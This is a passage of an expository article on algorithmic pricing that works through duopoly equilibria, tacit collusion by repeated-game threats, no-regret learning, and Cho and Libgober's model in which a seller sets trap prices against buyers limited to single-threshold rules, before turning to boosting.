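# Algorithmic pricing and strategic players: when markets guided by learning algorithms depart from rational play

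## Pricing games, equilibrium and learning algorithms

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set the price of a good, usually based on past prices and sales. It is common in online retail. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 sellers used algorithms to price roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon, and a press report that by 2018 the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes. Software also helps buyers. Advertisers use it to bid for ad space, and a sales platform can use it to advise customers whether to accept an offer.

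Economists usually predict prices in markets with few participants by treating the market as a game. They specify what each participant can do and earn, assume that everyone is rational, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody has reason to change. They developed this method with people and firms in mind. A pricing program that learns from data may not set the prices the method predicts, and a strategic player (a participant who anticipates how others, including algorithms, will respond and chooses accordingly) may be able to profit from the difference.

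### The as-if defence of rational models

Few economists believe that sellers set prices by solving equations. The usual defence of rational models, which goes back to Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on the methodology of positive economics, is that firms behave as if they did. Friedman argued that expert billiard players shoot as if they knew the geometry of the table, because otherwise they would not be experts. Likewise, a firm that stays in business must behave roughly as if it had calculated the most profitable course, even if its decisions came from habit or accident, because firms that behave otherwise lose money. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* goes further and does not assume that firms try to maximise profit. It treats the economy as a mechanism that selects among exploratory actions, much as natural selection does. As-if rational play is behaviour that matches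 what a fully informed, optimising player would do, however it comes about.

Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, disputes most economists' reading of Friedman, which is that a theory is only a tool for prediction and so unrealistic assumptions do no harm. Friedman praised unrealistic assumptions as a mark of significant theories, but someone who cared only about predictive success would have no reason to praise or blame assumptions at all. The dispute matters less for pricing algorithms than one might expect, because on either reading the defence requires behaviour to end up close to the optimum, and whether it does depends on the market.

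The usual benchmark for rational play is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows what players need to know to reach one. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, their choices form a Nash equilibrium almost by definition. Usually, though, players have only beliefs about what the others will do. With two players, those beliefs form an equilibrium if both players know the game, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes. With three or more, the result also requires that the players' beliefs be common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and that any differences between the beliefs come only from differences in information.

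These conditions are demanding, but they are sufficient, not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can always blunder into an equilibrium "by accident", even if nobody knows much. Algorithms could therefore reach one too. A typical pricing program has no information on whether its rival is rational, so if it reaches an equilibrium, it does so in some other way, and one has to examine how.

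Nash equilibria can also be hard to compute. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the result that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no procedure finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable amount of time. Hartline concludes that if algorithms cannot find these equilibria, neither can individuals, who are also algorithms in the sense that they turn inputs into outputs. However, the result concerns the worst case, and many pricing games are far easier, including the one below, which can be solved in two lines of algebra.

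Suppose the price of a used car depends on what the seller knows about its condition. A rational buyer who understands the seller's strategy treats the price as evidence of quality. An algorithm has only the records of earlier prices and how those purchases turned out. *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference* (Cho and Libgober, 2021) studies this kind of situation. In its model, the algorithm picks the rule that best fits the records, but only from a hypothesis class, a set of rules that its designer specified in advance, such as all rules of the form "buy if the price is below some threshold". If the rational reply lies outside the class, fitting more data will not produce it, and a seller who understands this limitation can set prices to exploit it. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the truth whatever its parameters. Cho and Libgober also note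 that the records need not show the right decision. A car bought at some price may have turned out badly even though most cars at that price are good, so the algorithm has to work out the best decision from outcomes that are sometimes misleading.

### Price competition and Nash equilibrium

The standard model of sellers who compete on price is Bertrand competition. All sellers set their prices at the same time, and customers respond. One round is the stage game, and the same sellers playing multiple rounds is a repeated game. A seller's best response is the price that earns it the most given the other sellers' prices. In a Nash equilibrium, every seller's price is a best response to the others' prices.

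In the model with identical products, all customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie split them equally. If two sellers charge the same price, clearly above cost, each has half the customers and could win practically all of them by charging a cent less. The incentive to undercut disappears only when price equals cost, so that is the equilibrium for sellers with the same costs. Bichler and colleagues note that if costs differ, the low-cost seller typically charges the high-cost seller's cost or just below it.

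Most real products differ a little. Some customers prefer one brand of coffee or live nearer to one petrol station, so a seller who charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. This gives each seller some market power, and equilibrium prices are therefore above cost but below what a monopolist would charge.

A small example makes this concrete. It comes from simulations by Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, stripped here of the random noise that they add to demand. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells

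quantity = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

A seller that charges *p* against a rival's price *r* therefore earns *p* × (2.5 − *p* + 0.4*r*). This profit is highest at

best response = 1.25 + 0.2*r*.

If both sellers best respond and charge the same price, then *p* = 1.25 + 0.2*p*, which gives *p* = 1.5625. This is the Nash equilibrium price of the stage game, called the competitive price here. It is well above the cost of zero because the products differ. Each seller earns 2.441 per round.

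If the two sellers set prices as one firm, they would maximise joint profit by charging 2.083 each, the monopoly price, and each would earn 2.604. Economists call any price above 1.5625 in this market supracompetitive, whatever its cause. However, a seller's best response to a rival charging 2.083 is to charge 1.667, which earns it 2.778 for that round and leaves the rival with 2.257.

The selection version of the as-if defence also has a weakness here. Two sellers who both charge 2.083 earn more than two who both best respond at 1.5625, so a process that rewards profit will not necessarily eliminate the pair that fails to optimise. Selection supports Friedman's argument when a firm's profit depends only on its own choices and fixed conditions, but it is much less reliable when profit also depends on another firm's choices.

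### Commitment

In the stage game, both sellers move at once. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied what happens when one player, the leader, can commit to a strategy first and the other, the follower, best responds to it. The most the leader can earn this way is called the Stackelberg value.

In the duopoly, a leader knows that the follower will answer a price of *p* with 1.25 + 0.2*p*. The leader's best commitment is 1.630, and the follower then charges 1.576. The leader earns 2.446 and the follower 2.484. Both earn more than in the Nash equilibrium, and the follower gains more because it benefits from the leader's higher price while charging slightly less. This outcome depends entirely on the leader's commitment. Once the follower has settled on 1.576, the leader would prefer to drop to about 1.565, and a follower that expected this would have set a lower price.

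### Repetition and the threat of punishment

A one-round temptation matters less when many more rounds follow. Suppose each seller charges 2.083 until either one departs from that price, and then charges 1.5625 for ever. This strategy, called a grim trigger, is the simplest example of a reward-punishment scheme, which keeps prices high by making a rival's price cut unprofitable in later rounds.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the sellers care about the future. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that sticks to the plan earns 2.604 in every round, worth 2.604/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts its price earns 2.778 once and 2.441 in every round after that. Sticking to the plan is at least as good when

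2.604/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.778 + δ × 2.441/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to δ ≥ (2.778 − 2.604)/(2.778 − 2.441), or about 0.516. The threat is also credible. Once the punishment has begun, both sellers are playing the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and neither can gain by calling it off alone.

A discount factor of 0.516 is very low. A seller with that factor values a dollar in the next round at about 52 cents now, and practically every business is more patient than that when a round lasts a day or ten minutes. If a price cut goes unanswered for ten rounds instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.936, which is still modest for rounds that short. Impatience is therefore unlikely to keep algorithmic sellers from supporting high prices with threats. It is harder to explain how two programs with no prior understanding with each other would arrive at such a plan.

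They would also have many plans to choose from. A similar trigger supports a price of 1.80 for any discount factor above about 0.24, and it supports every other price between the competitive and the monopoly level if the sellers are patient enough. This is an instance of the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs as equilibria of a repeated game. Because so many outcomes qualify, equilibrium is a poor guide to what will happen in a repeated market. Researchers on algorithmic pricing therefore measure departures from the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which in the duopoly is a single price.

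Their usual yardstick is the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The surplus-capture ratio, as Wu and Zeevi call it, is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. They credit it to a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues that set off much of the current research. A single seller's ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as it does in the duopoly.

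| Situation | Prices (seller 1, seller 2) | Profits per round | Profit gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.563, 1.563 | 2.441, 2.441 | 0, 0 |
| Seller 1 commits first | 1.630, 1.576 | 2.446, 2.484 | 0.03, 0.26 |
| Both charge 1.80 | 1.800, 1.800 | 2.556, 2.556 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 2.083, 2.083 | 2.604, 2.604 | 1, 1 |
| Seller 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.667, 2.083 | 2.778, 2.257 | 2.07, −1.13 |

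A price of 1.80 is less than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price, yet it yields 70% of the extra profit. Profit is fairly flat near its peak, so firms can gain much of it without pricing very close to the monopoly level.

### Regret

Game theory describes where rational players end up. To describe software that starts out ignorant and adjusts as it goes, computer scientists use a different standard, regret. Let *uₜ(a)* be the payoff that action *a* would have earned in round *t*, and let *aₜ* be the action that the player actually took. After *n* rounds,

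regret = (1/*n*) × [ max over *a* of Σ *uₜ(a)* − Σ *uₜ(aₜ)* ],

where the sums run over all *n* rounds. In words, it is the average gap between what the player earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the rounds go on, against any sequence of opponents' moves.

Swap regret is stricter. It asks, for each action that the player used, whether replacing that action throughout by some other one would have earned more:

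swap regret = (1/*n*) × [ max over *f* of Σ *uₜ(f(aₜ))* − Σ *uₜ(aₜ)* ].

Here *f* is any rule that assigns each action a replacement, which may be the action itself. The duopoly shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a seller can charge 1.45, 1.60 or 1.75. Its rival charges 1.00 for fifty rounds and then 2.50 for fifty more, and the seller responds with 1.45 and then 1.60.

| Rounds | Rival's price | Seller's price | Profit at 1.45 | Profit at 1.60 | Profit at 1.75 |
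|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 2.1025 | 2.0800 | 2.0125 |
| 51–100 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 2.9725 | 3.0400 | 3.0625 |
| Average | | | 2.5375 | 2.5600 | 2.5375 |

The seller earned 2.5713 per round on average, more than the 2.5600 it would have earned at the best fixed price, 1.60, so its regret is slightly negative (−0.011). But if it had charged 1.75 whenever it charged 1.60, it would have averaged 2.5825, so its swap regret is +0.011. Hartline's intuition for this stricter measure is that the seller, by changing its price when it did, revealed that it had information about the market, and swap regret measures whether it made full use of that information.

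When every player's regret vanishes, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint actions from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action for the whole game. When every player's swap regret vanishes, the record approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain even by choosing a separate replacement for each action it plays. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. These guarantees are therefore weaker than a guarantee of Nash play, but ordinary software can meet them.

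Both formulas hold the opponents' moves fixed, so they ignore how a rival would have reacted to a different price. Two sellers who sustain the monopoly price by grim trigger each have a regret of 0.174 per round, the extra profit each would seem to have gained by charging 1.667 throughout. But a seller that tried this would have started a price war. Low regret is therefore a form of rationality for the stage game, and a patient player of the repeated game may be right to have high regret.

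Low regret does not mean high profit either. If the rival always charges 1.00, a seller that always charges 1.45 has no regret but a profit gain of about −2.1. Wu and Zeevi use both measures for this reason, although they compute regret against the best response in each round, which is a stricter standard than the best fixed price.

### Exponential weights, a no-regret algorithm

A no-regret algorithm has to randomise, because an adversary who can predict a deterministic algorithm's next move can always make it a bad one. Hartline shows how badly a learner can do by always picking the action that has earned the most so far. With two actions, an adversary can arrange for the learner's choice to earn nothing in every round, even though either action played throughout would have earned a payoff in about half the rounds.

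Exponential weights does this in a simple way. The algorithm keeps a running total *U* of what each action would have earned so far and gives the action a weight of

(1 + ε)^(*U*/*h*),

where *h* is the largest possible payoff in a round and ε is a learning rate. It then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Take ε = 1, two actions, and payoffs of either 0 or 1, so that an action's weight doubles each time it pays. Suppose the first action pays in rounds 1 and 2 and the second in rounds 3 and 4. The weights before each round are (1, 1), (2, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 2). The algorithm picks the paying action with probability 1/2, then 2/3, then 1/5, then 1/3, and expects to earn 1.7 in total. Either fixed action would have earned 2, so its regret is 0.3 over four rounds, or 0.075 per round.

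With *k* actions, *n* rounds and ε set to √(ln *k*/*n*), expected regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k*/*n*). Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. Adding more actions raises it only a little, because it depends on the logarithm of *k*.

Suppose the sellers in the duopoly choose among ten prices, including 1.667 and 2.083, and never charge more than 2.50, so that *h* is about 3.06. The bound falls below 0.174, the regret from always charging the monopoly price, after roughly 2,900 rounds. Before then, the guarantee alone does not rule out that both sellers charge 2.083 in every round. Those 2,900 rounds take about three weeks if sellers change prices every ten minutes, and about eight years if they change them once a day.

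This version of the algorithm also ignores a handicap that real sellers face, which is that they see what they earned at the price they charged but not what they would have earned at the other nine. The usual remedy is to set aside some probability for exploration, the deliberate trial of actions that do not currently look best, and to scale up the observed earnings. If the algorithm charged a price with probability 0.1 and earned 2, it records 20 for that price and zero for the others, so that the records are right on average. A well-known algorithm of this type, Exp3, has a regret bound of 2.63*h*√(*k* ln *k*/*n*), and in the ten-price example that bound takes about 50,000 rounds to fall below 0.174. These are worst-case figures and learning is often much faster in practice, but they show why "no regret in the long run" can guarantee little about the short run.

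Exponential weights does not guarantee low swap regret on its own. A construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour guarantees it by running one copy of the algorithm for each action, with each copy handling the rounds in which the combined algorithm plays that action. Low swap regret can matter because exponential weights is mean-based, meaning it almost always plays an action whose total past payoff is close to the highest, and a strategic opponent can exploit this.

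### Three things called collusion

People use the word "collusion" for at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about pricing algorithms comes from sliding between them.

Sellers can communicate, agree on a price and stick to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls this explicit collusion, and competition law is mostly concerned with it. Sellers can use algorithms to carry out the agreement. Bichler and colleagues mention a British case in which online poster retailers ran a cartel and used simple pricing software to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

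Sellers can sustain a reward-punishment scheme like the grim trigger without an agreement or any contact. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects to lose more from a price cut than it would gain. This is the core of what the OECD calls tacit collusion, which competitors maintain "by recognizing their mutual interdependence".

Finally, prices may be high without any threat holding them up. A seller may have misjudged demand, or two learning programs may have settled on a high price because neither has tried lower prices enough. A seller that cut its price might well go unpunished. Hartline points out that a seller who posts a high price without understanding whether it is a good idea looks just like a Stackelberg leader who chose it strategically.

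Bichler and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as a form of tacit collusion in which learning algorithms produce prices above the Nash equilibrium of the stage game without being programmed to. This price criterion is broader than tacit collusion because it also covers prices that are high by mistake, including those of programs that keep no record of a rival's prices and so cannot "recognise" any interdependence. Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in much of the experimental research, can produce high prices through tacit collusion or by mistake, depending on what information the programmer lets it use.

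In a calm market, the price data look the same whether the two sellers in the duopoly agreed to charge 2.083, fear each other's reaction to a cut, or have never found out that cutting to 1.667 is more profitable. An agreement may leave traces in emails. To tell a punishment scheme from a mistake, one can force one seller down to 1.667 for a round and watch the other. Under a grim trigger, the rival drops to 1.5625 and stays there, so the cut eventually lowers the profit of the seller that made it. If the rival does not react, the cut was profitable all along, and not making it was a mistake.

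## How a seller exploits buyers limited to simple rules

The customers in the duopoly follow a fixed demand formula. When customers instead let software decide for them, their choices depend on what the software learns from past prices, which the seller chooses. Cho and Libgober built their 2021 model for this situation. In it, an informed, strategic sender faces a stream of receivers who each play only once and have an algorithm recommend their actions. Below, the sender is a seller and the receivers are buyers, but the model also covers a shipping company that knows how risky its routes are and wants insurance, or a worker whose education signals ability to employers.

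### The sender and the algorithm

Before trading starts, the seller commits to a strategy that assigns a price, or a lottery over prices, to each possible state of the world, such as the quality of the good. In every round, the state is drawn at random, only the seller sees it, and the strategy produces a price. The algorithm receives the price and recommends buying or not buying, then records the price and how well each choice would have turned out. The algorithm's designer also commits in advance, without knowing the details of the market, much as a sales platform might write one program for many products. Both sides care about their long-run average payoff.

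The algorithm's difficulty is what Cho and Libgober call strategic inference. Suppose a good is worth 10 to a buyer in the high state and 4 in the low state, and the price is 7. The buyer gains 3 by buying if the seller charges 7 only in the high state, but loses 3 if the seller charges 7 only in the low state. If the seller always charges 7 and the states are equally likely, the buyer breaks even on average. So nobody can know whether to buy at 7 without knowing something about the seller's strategy.

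The algorithm uses only its records to pick the best-fitting rule in its hypothesis class, with each mistake weighted by how much it matters. Cho and Libgober focus mainly on single-threshold rules, which have one cut-off price and an action for each side of it. Examples are "buy only below 5", "buy only above 8", "always buy" and "never buy". If an offer has several terms, such as an insurance premium and a payout, the cut-off becomes a straight line through the space of possible offers.

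### Rubinstein's monopoly

The method for exploiting such rules predates the current interest in algorithms. Rubinstein (1993), in *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model*, studied a single seller whose customers differ in their ability to process information. Some can divide the range of prices with only one cut-off, while others can use two and so can also follow a rule like "buy unless the price is between 5 and 8". The working-paper version, Rubinstein (1991), points out that recognising a price can take some work, because an offer is often a long list of product features, payment arrangements and warranties that the buyer has to reduce to a number.

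In Cho and Libgober's version, the good is worth *v*_H to every buyer in the high state and *v*_L in the low state. It costs the seller *c*_L to supply in the low state. In the high state it costs *c*₁ to serve a threshold buyer and *c*₂ to serve a rational one. Threshold buyers make up a share *r* of the market. The model assumes

*c*₁ > *v*_H > *c*₂ > *v*_L > *c*_L, and *r* *c*₁ + (1 − *r*) *c*₂ > *v*_H.

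Suppose a high state and a low state are equally likely, and half of the buyers are rational while the other half follow a threshold rule. The product is worth 10 to buyers in the high state and 4 in the low state. Serving either type costs the seller nothing in the low state, but in the high state a rational buyer costs 8 and a threshold buyer costs 14. In the high state, the seller would like to sell only to the rational buyers, but it cannot tell the two types apart. Selling to everyone would cost 11 per buyer on average, which is more than the 10 that buyers would pay at most.

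There is no obvious reason for a customer's software to affect the cost of serving that customer, and in Rubinstein's original model it doesn't. Instead, the cost of a unit in the high state rises once the seller has sold a certain quantity, because the seller could have sold the additional units in another market. All the profits below stay the same if the first half of the buyers cost 8 each to serve and the rest cost 14.

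Now suppose every buyer is rational. The seller's best strategy is to charge 4 (or slightly less) in the low state and 10 in the high state. Buyers accept prices up to 4 and refuse anything higher. The seller earns 4 half the time, or 2 per buyer per round on average.

The seller cannot do better with a cleverer strategy. Let *h* be the probability of the high state given some price. Rational buyers will pay at most 10*h* + 4(1 − *h*) at that price, and serving them costs 11*h* on average, so the seller's profit is at most 4(1 − *h*) − *h*. Each sale in the low state contributes at most 4, and each sale in the high state loses at least 1. Since the low state occurs half the time, the average profit cannot exceed 2. Charging 7 in both states, for example, earns 7 − 5.5 = 1.5.

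This outcome is also wasteful, because no trade takes place in the high state even though a rational buyer values the good at 10 and costs 8 to serve.

### Setting the trap

With threshold buyers in the market, the seller can do better by using three prices. In the high state it charges 9.95. In the low state it charges 3.90 most of the time, but with probability 0.05 it charges 7.

| State | Price | Overall probability | Buyer's gain from buying | Gain × probability |
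|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.90 | 0.475 | 0.10 | 0.0475 |
| Low | 7.00 | 0.025 | −3.00 | −0.0750 |
| High | 9.95 | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.0250 |

A buyer should accept 3.90 and 9.95 and refuse 7, but no single cut-off does this. These are the available rules:

| Rule | Accepts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only below a cut-off between 3.90 and 7 | 3.90 | 0.0475 |
| Buy only above a cut-off between 7 and 9.95 | 9.95 | 0.0250 |
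| Never buy | nothing | 0 |
| Always buy | everything | −0.0025 |
| Buy only below a cut-off between 7 and 9.95 | 3.90, 7 | −0.0275 |
| Buy only above a cut-off between 3.90 and 7 | 7, 9.95 | −0.0500 |
| Two cut-offs (rational buyers only) | 3.90, 9.95 | 0.0725 |

A threshold buyer does best by buying only at the low price, while rational buyers also buy at 9.95. In the low state, the seller therefore sells to everyone at 3.90, which contributes 0.475 × 3.90 = 1.8525, and sells nothing at 7. In the high state, it sells only to the rational half, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × (9.95 − 8) = 0.4875. The total is 2.34, or 17% more than the rational benchmark.

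The price of 7 earns nothing directly. The seller includes it to make threshold buyers so wary of high prices that they don't buy at 9.95, when they would be expensive to serve. If all buyers were rational, they would all accept 9.95, and the same three prices would earn the seller only about 1.33. The seller gains from having both types of buyer because it can use complex prices to separate them.

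The trap can be rare, as long as it is frequent enough to make "always buy" worse than buying only at 3.90. At these prices, that means a probability above one in sixty in the low state. The seller can also shrink the discounts it leaves buyers. With prices of 3.98 and 9.99 and a trap probability of 0.005, it earns about 2.48. The limit by Rubinstein's general formula is 2.5, the most the seller could earn even if it could turn threshold buyers away in the high state.

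The seller exploits a limitation in the threshold buyers' rules, but in this market those buyers are no poorer than they would be if everyone were rational. They gain 0.0475 per round, which is less than they would gain with a second cut-off, while rational buyers in the benchmark gain essentially nothing. Total surplus rises from 2 to 2.40 because the seller and rational buyers now trade in the high state.

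Once the trap price has appeared in the algorithm's records, more data would not help. Cho and Libgober show that a single cut-off fitted to the records from such a strategy settles between the low price and the trap price, here between 3.90 and 7. The trap appears on average once in 40 rounds, and until it does, "always buy" looks best. The result also depends on the algorithm weighing mistakes by their cost. An algorithm that only counted mistakes would always buy, since that is the right choice in 97.5% of rounds. It would lose a little money, but the seller would earn only about 1.42, less than without the trap.

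The seller must also be able to commit. Once the buyers have settled on their rules, a seller in the low state could charge 9.95, sell to the rational half and earn 4.975 per round instead of 3.90. If it did this regularly, 9.95 would no longer be evidence of the high state, and rational buyers would stop paying it. Rubinstein also assumes the seller must serve everyone who accepts the posted price. In his version, a seller who could cap the quantity it sells in the high state would not need a trap.

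Rubinstein's threshold buyers can manage only one cut-off, yet they choose it perfectly. This is a strange way to describe people, and Rubinstein himself remarks on it. It describes software much more naturally, because software often searches a narrow class of rules very thoroughly.

### Why more thresholds only move the problem

Buyers normally accept low prices and refuse high ones. In the trap, the best reply goes from yes to no and back to yes as the price rises, which a single-threshold rule cannot match because it can switch only once. The best reply switches twice because the price is both what the buyer pays and evidence of what the good is worth. A price of 9.95 is good enough evidence to justify paying it, but a price of 7 is not.

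Cho and Libgober generalise the trap beyond monopoly pricing. Suppose the sender most wants the receiver to accept a lower price in one state and refuse a higher price in the other. Suppose also that the receiver is willing to accept the lower price in the first state, is indifferent at the higher price in the second, and gains less from accepting as the price rises. (They state that the gain increases with the price, but their proof works only if it decreases.) Then a sender facing a receiver limited to single-threshold rules can get as close as it likes to its favourite outcome, even if a rational receiver would not have acted as the sender wanted.

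A second cut-off lets buyers avoid this trap, but the seller can set another. Suppose that half of the buyers can now use two cut-offs and cost 14 to serve in the high state, while the other half can use three or more and cost 8. In the low state, the seller charges 3.90 with probability 0.93, 7 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.02. In the high state, it still charges 9.95. Buyers should now accept 3.90 and 9.95 and refuse 7 and 10, which takes three cut-offs. A buyer with two cut-offs who accepts both 3.90 and 9.95 must also accept either 10, which leaves a gain of 0.0115 per round, or 7, which leaves a loss. Buying only at 9.95 gains 0.025, and buying only at 3.90 gains 0.0465. The buyer therefore buys only at 3.90, and the seller earns about 2.30. Cho and Libgober argue that a similar scheme works against any finite number of thresholds.

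Cho and Libgober's solution keeps the simple rules and combines them by a method called boosting. The alternative is to give the algorithm a very rich class of rules from the start, but finding the best rule in a large class can take a lot of computation, and a rich class may have poor statistical properties.

Other simple rules share the weakness of thresholds. Rubinstein's second version splits the price into two parts, such as a base price and a fee. The simpler buyers can score each part, add the scores and accept if the total is below some limit. In the high state the seller charges 4.975 + 4.975. In the low state it usually charges 1.95 + 1.95, but sometimes it sets a trap by charging 4.975 for one part and 1.95 for the other. The buyer would like to accept the two matched offers and refuse the two mixed ones.

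No choice of scores does this. The two matched offers together contain each part at each level exactly once, as do the two mixed offers, so the two pairs have the same combined score. But accepting both matched offers requires their combined score to be below twice the limit, while refusing both mixed offers requires theirs to be at least twice the limit. More elaborate scores for the individual parts do not help, because the buyer would have to consider the two parts together. With the same probabilities as before, the seller again earns 2.34.

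Sellers can also hide information in the order of prices. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities*, describe markets in which prices follow a pattern unrelated to costs or demand, which only the more competent participants can recognise. They use de Bruijn sequences, which are cycles that contain every possible string of a given length exactly once. A simple example is low, low, high, high, repeated. Someone who remembers only the last price finds low and high equally likely to come next, while someone who remembers the last two can predict every price.

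### A misspecification that the opponent creates

In the rational benchmark, the buyers' best reply is to accept prices up to 4 and refuse higher ones. This is a single-threshold rule, so it is in the algorithm's hypothesis class, and a designer who tested the algorithm on records from that market would find no problem. The class lacks the correct rule only when the seller switches to the three-price strategy, and the seller switches because buyers limited to single-threshold rules can't respond correctly to it. Cho and Libgober call this endogenous misspecification.

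A wrong model can be harmless when the world is more complicated than the model but does not react to it, as is usually the case. *Learning Underspecified Models* (Cho and Libgober, 2022) shows that a monopolist who fits a straight line to a curved demand function can still learn the right price under fairly general conditions. A strategic opponent, however, has a reason to look for situations in which the model's errors matter. Good performance on past data is therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm will do once sellers know how it works.

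Complexity does not always help, however. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers a receiver who responds rationally but has to estimate the sender's strategy from samples. It finds that schemes with few signals serve the sender well because the receiver can learn them more easily. Rubinstein's seller, by contrast, wants some buyers to understand its prices and others not to.

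The effect of unequal ability also appears when firms compete. In the model of *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (2024), consumers differ in how well they can decipher prices, and both prices and add-on charges depart from their rational levels. Researchers have also begun to study the question with current AI systems. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI buyers that can process only a limited amount of text choose between two sellers. Each seller can present its contract in simpler or more complex ways that lead to the same payment, and every fee is disclosed. This design separates the difficulty of processing an offer from the problem of hidden fees.

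### When a simple rule helps its user

A limited rule can also be an advantage if its user can commit to it. Suppose a good is worth 4 to a buyer and costs the seller 1. The seller knows that a rational buyer will accept any price below 4, so it charges just under 4 and keeps nearly all the gains from trade. If the buyer's software instead refuses any price above 1.10, and the seller knows this, the seller charges 1.10 because the most it can earn is 0.10. A rational buyer cannot credibly make the same threat, because if the seller charged 3.90, the buyer would still gain by accepting.

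Cho and Libgober prove a general version of this. They assume that the sender's gain from a sale does not depend on the state and is a concave (possibly linear) function of the terms. Then, for any terms that leave the sender some gain, there is a single-threshold rule that makes the sender offer exactly those terms.

The seller's gain depends on the state in Rubinstein's market, but commitment can work there too. Suppose the threshold buyers commit never to pay more than 2.05. In the low state, the seller can charge 2.05 and sell to everyone, or charge just under 4, sell only to the rational half, and earn just under 2 on average. It therefore prefers 2.05. The threshold buyers then gain 0.975 per round on average, about twenty times what they gained in the trap. Their new rule comes from the same hypothesis class.

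This cut-off, by contrast, does not respond to data. Buying at 3.90 is better than refusing, so an algorithm that fits its cut-off to the records would raise it until that advantage was gone. Fixing the cut-off in advance avoids this but requires the designer to know a good deal about the market. With a cut-off of 1.95, for example, the seller would ignore the threshold buyers and they would gain nothing. The need for this knowledge is a serious obstacle for a platform that wants one program for many products.

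In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet found a similar advantage in repeated games. Their weaker player must use a finite automaton, a simple program with a fixed number of internal states, and in some games it can "blackmail" a fully rational opponent. The advantage disappears in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the rational player can limit the weaker player to the payoff it could guarantee itself against any opponent. Committing to refuse a deal helps only if the opponent also loses without one.

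A simple model can help even in a zero-sum game, because it averages out some of the errors in noisy data. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (Spiegler and Waizmann, 2026) studies players whose software predicts the opponent's behaviour from noisy records, using whichever available model predicts new data best. In one example, two players can accept or decline a bet whose winner depends on which of two states holds, and both know the state. Rational players never lose money on such a bet, but bad data can make it look as if the opponent is taking the opposite side, and a player may then accept a bet it is bound to lose. One player's software has only the correct, detailed model, which treats the two states separately, while the other's can also use a coarse model that pools them. When the errors are very large (more than 0.75 in estimating a probability), the player with only the detailed model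 loses 1/8 per round on average. When they are between 0.5 and 0.75, that player gains 1/16, so the coarse model is an advantage only when the data are bad enough.

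## How combining simple rules restores rational play

A buyer using a single threshold cannot accept prices of 3.90 and 9.95 while refusing 7, and the seller exploited this limitation. Combining several single-threshold rules by vote makes that pattern of choices possible. Cho and Libgober show that an algorithm can find suitable rules and votes from past data, and that a seller facing such an algorithm does best in the long run by pricing as if its customers were rational.

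### Weak learnability

Suppose each price has a correct reply and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A rule's error is the total weight of the prices it gets wrong, so a coin flip has an expected error of 1/2. A hypothesis class is weakly learnable if there is some ρ > 0 such that, under every weighting, at least one rule in the class has an error of at most 1/2 − ρ. The rule can differ between weightings and ρ can be small, but the condition is demanding because the same ρ must hold for every weighting.

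In the trap, the correct replies to 3.90, 7 and 9.95 are buy, refuse and buy. The rule "low only" (buy only below a cut-off between 3.90 and 7) is wrong only at 9.95, "high only" is wrong only at 3.90, and "always buy" is wrong only at 7. The weights on the three prices add up to 1, so at least one price has a weight of 1/3 or less, and the rule that fails only at that price has an error of at most 1/3. Here ρ is therefore 1/6. Shalev-Shwartz uses the same pattern as a classroom example in *Introduction to Machine Learning*.

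Single-threshold rules are weakly learnable for any finite set of prices. "Always buy" and "never buy" are opposites, so one of them has an error of at most 1/2. A rule with its cut-off just below the highest price can do better by giving the correct reply at that price and the better of the two constant replies at all others. Its error is at most (1 − *w*)/2, where *w* is the weight on the highest price. If *w* is zero, the same argument applies to the highest price with positive weight. Cho and Libgober extend the argument to offers with several terms by separating one extreme offer from the rest with a straight line. Alon, Gonen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Simple Learners*, prove that with *n* prices some single-threshold rule always has an error of at most 1/2 − 1/(2*n*), which for three prices is again 1/3.

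A class of rules can also be too limited for combining them to help. Suppose it contains only "always buy" and "never buy". If a price the buyer should accept and a price the buyer should refuse have equal weight, each rule has an error of exactly 1/2. No vote among these rules can do better, because it produces the same decision at every price.

### Adaptive Boosting step by step

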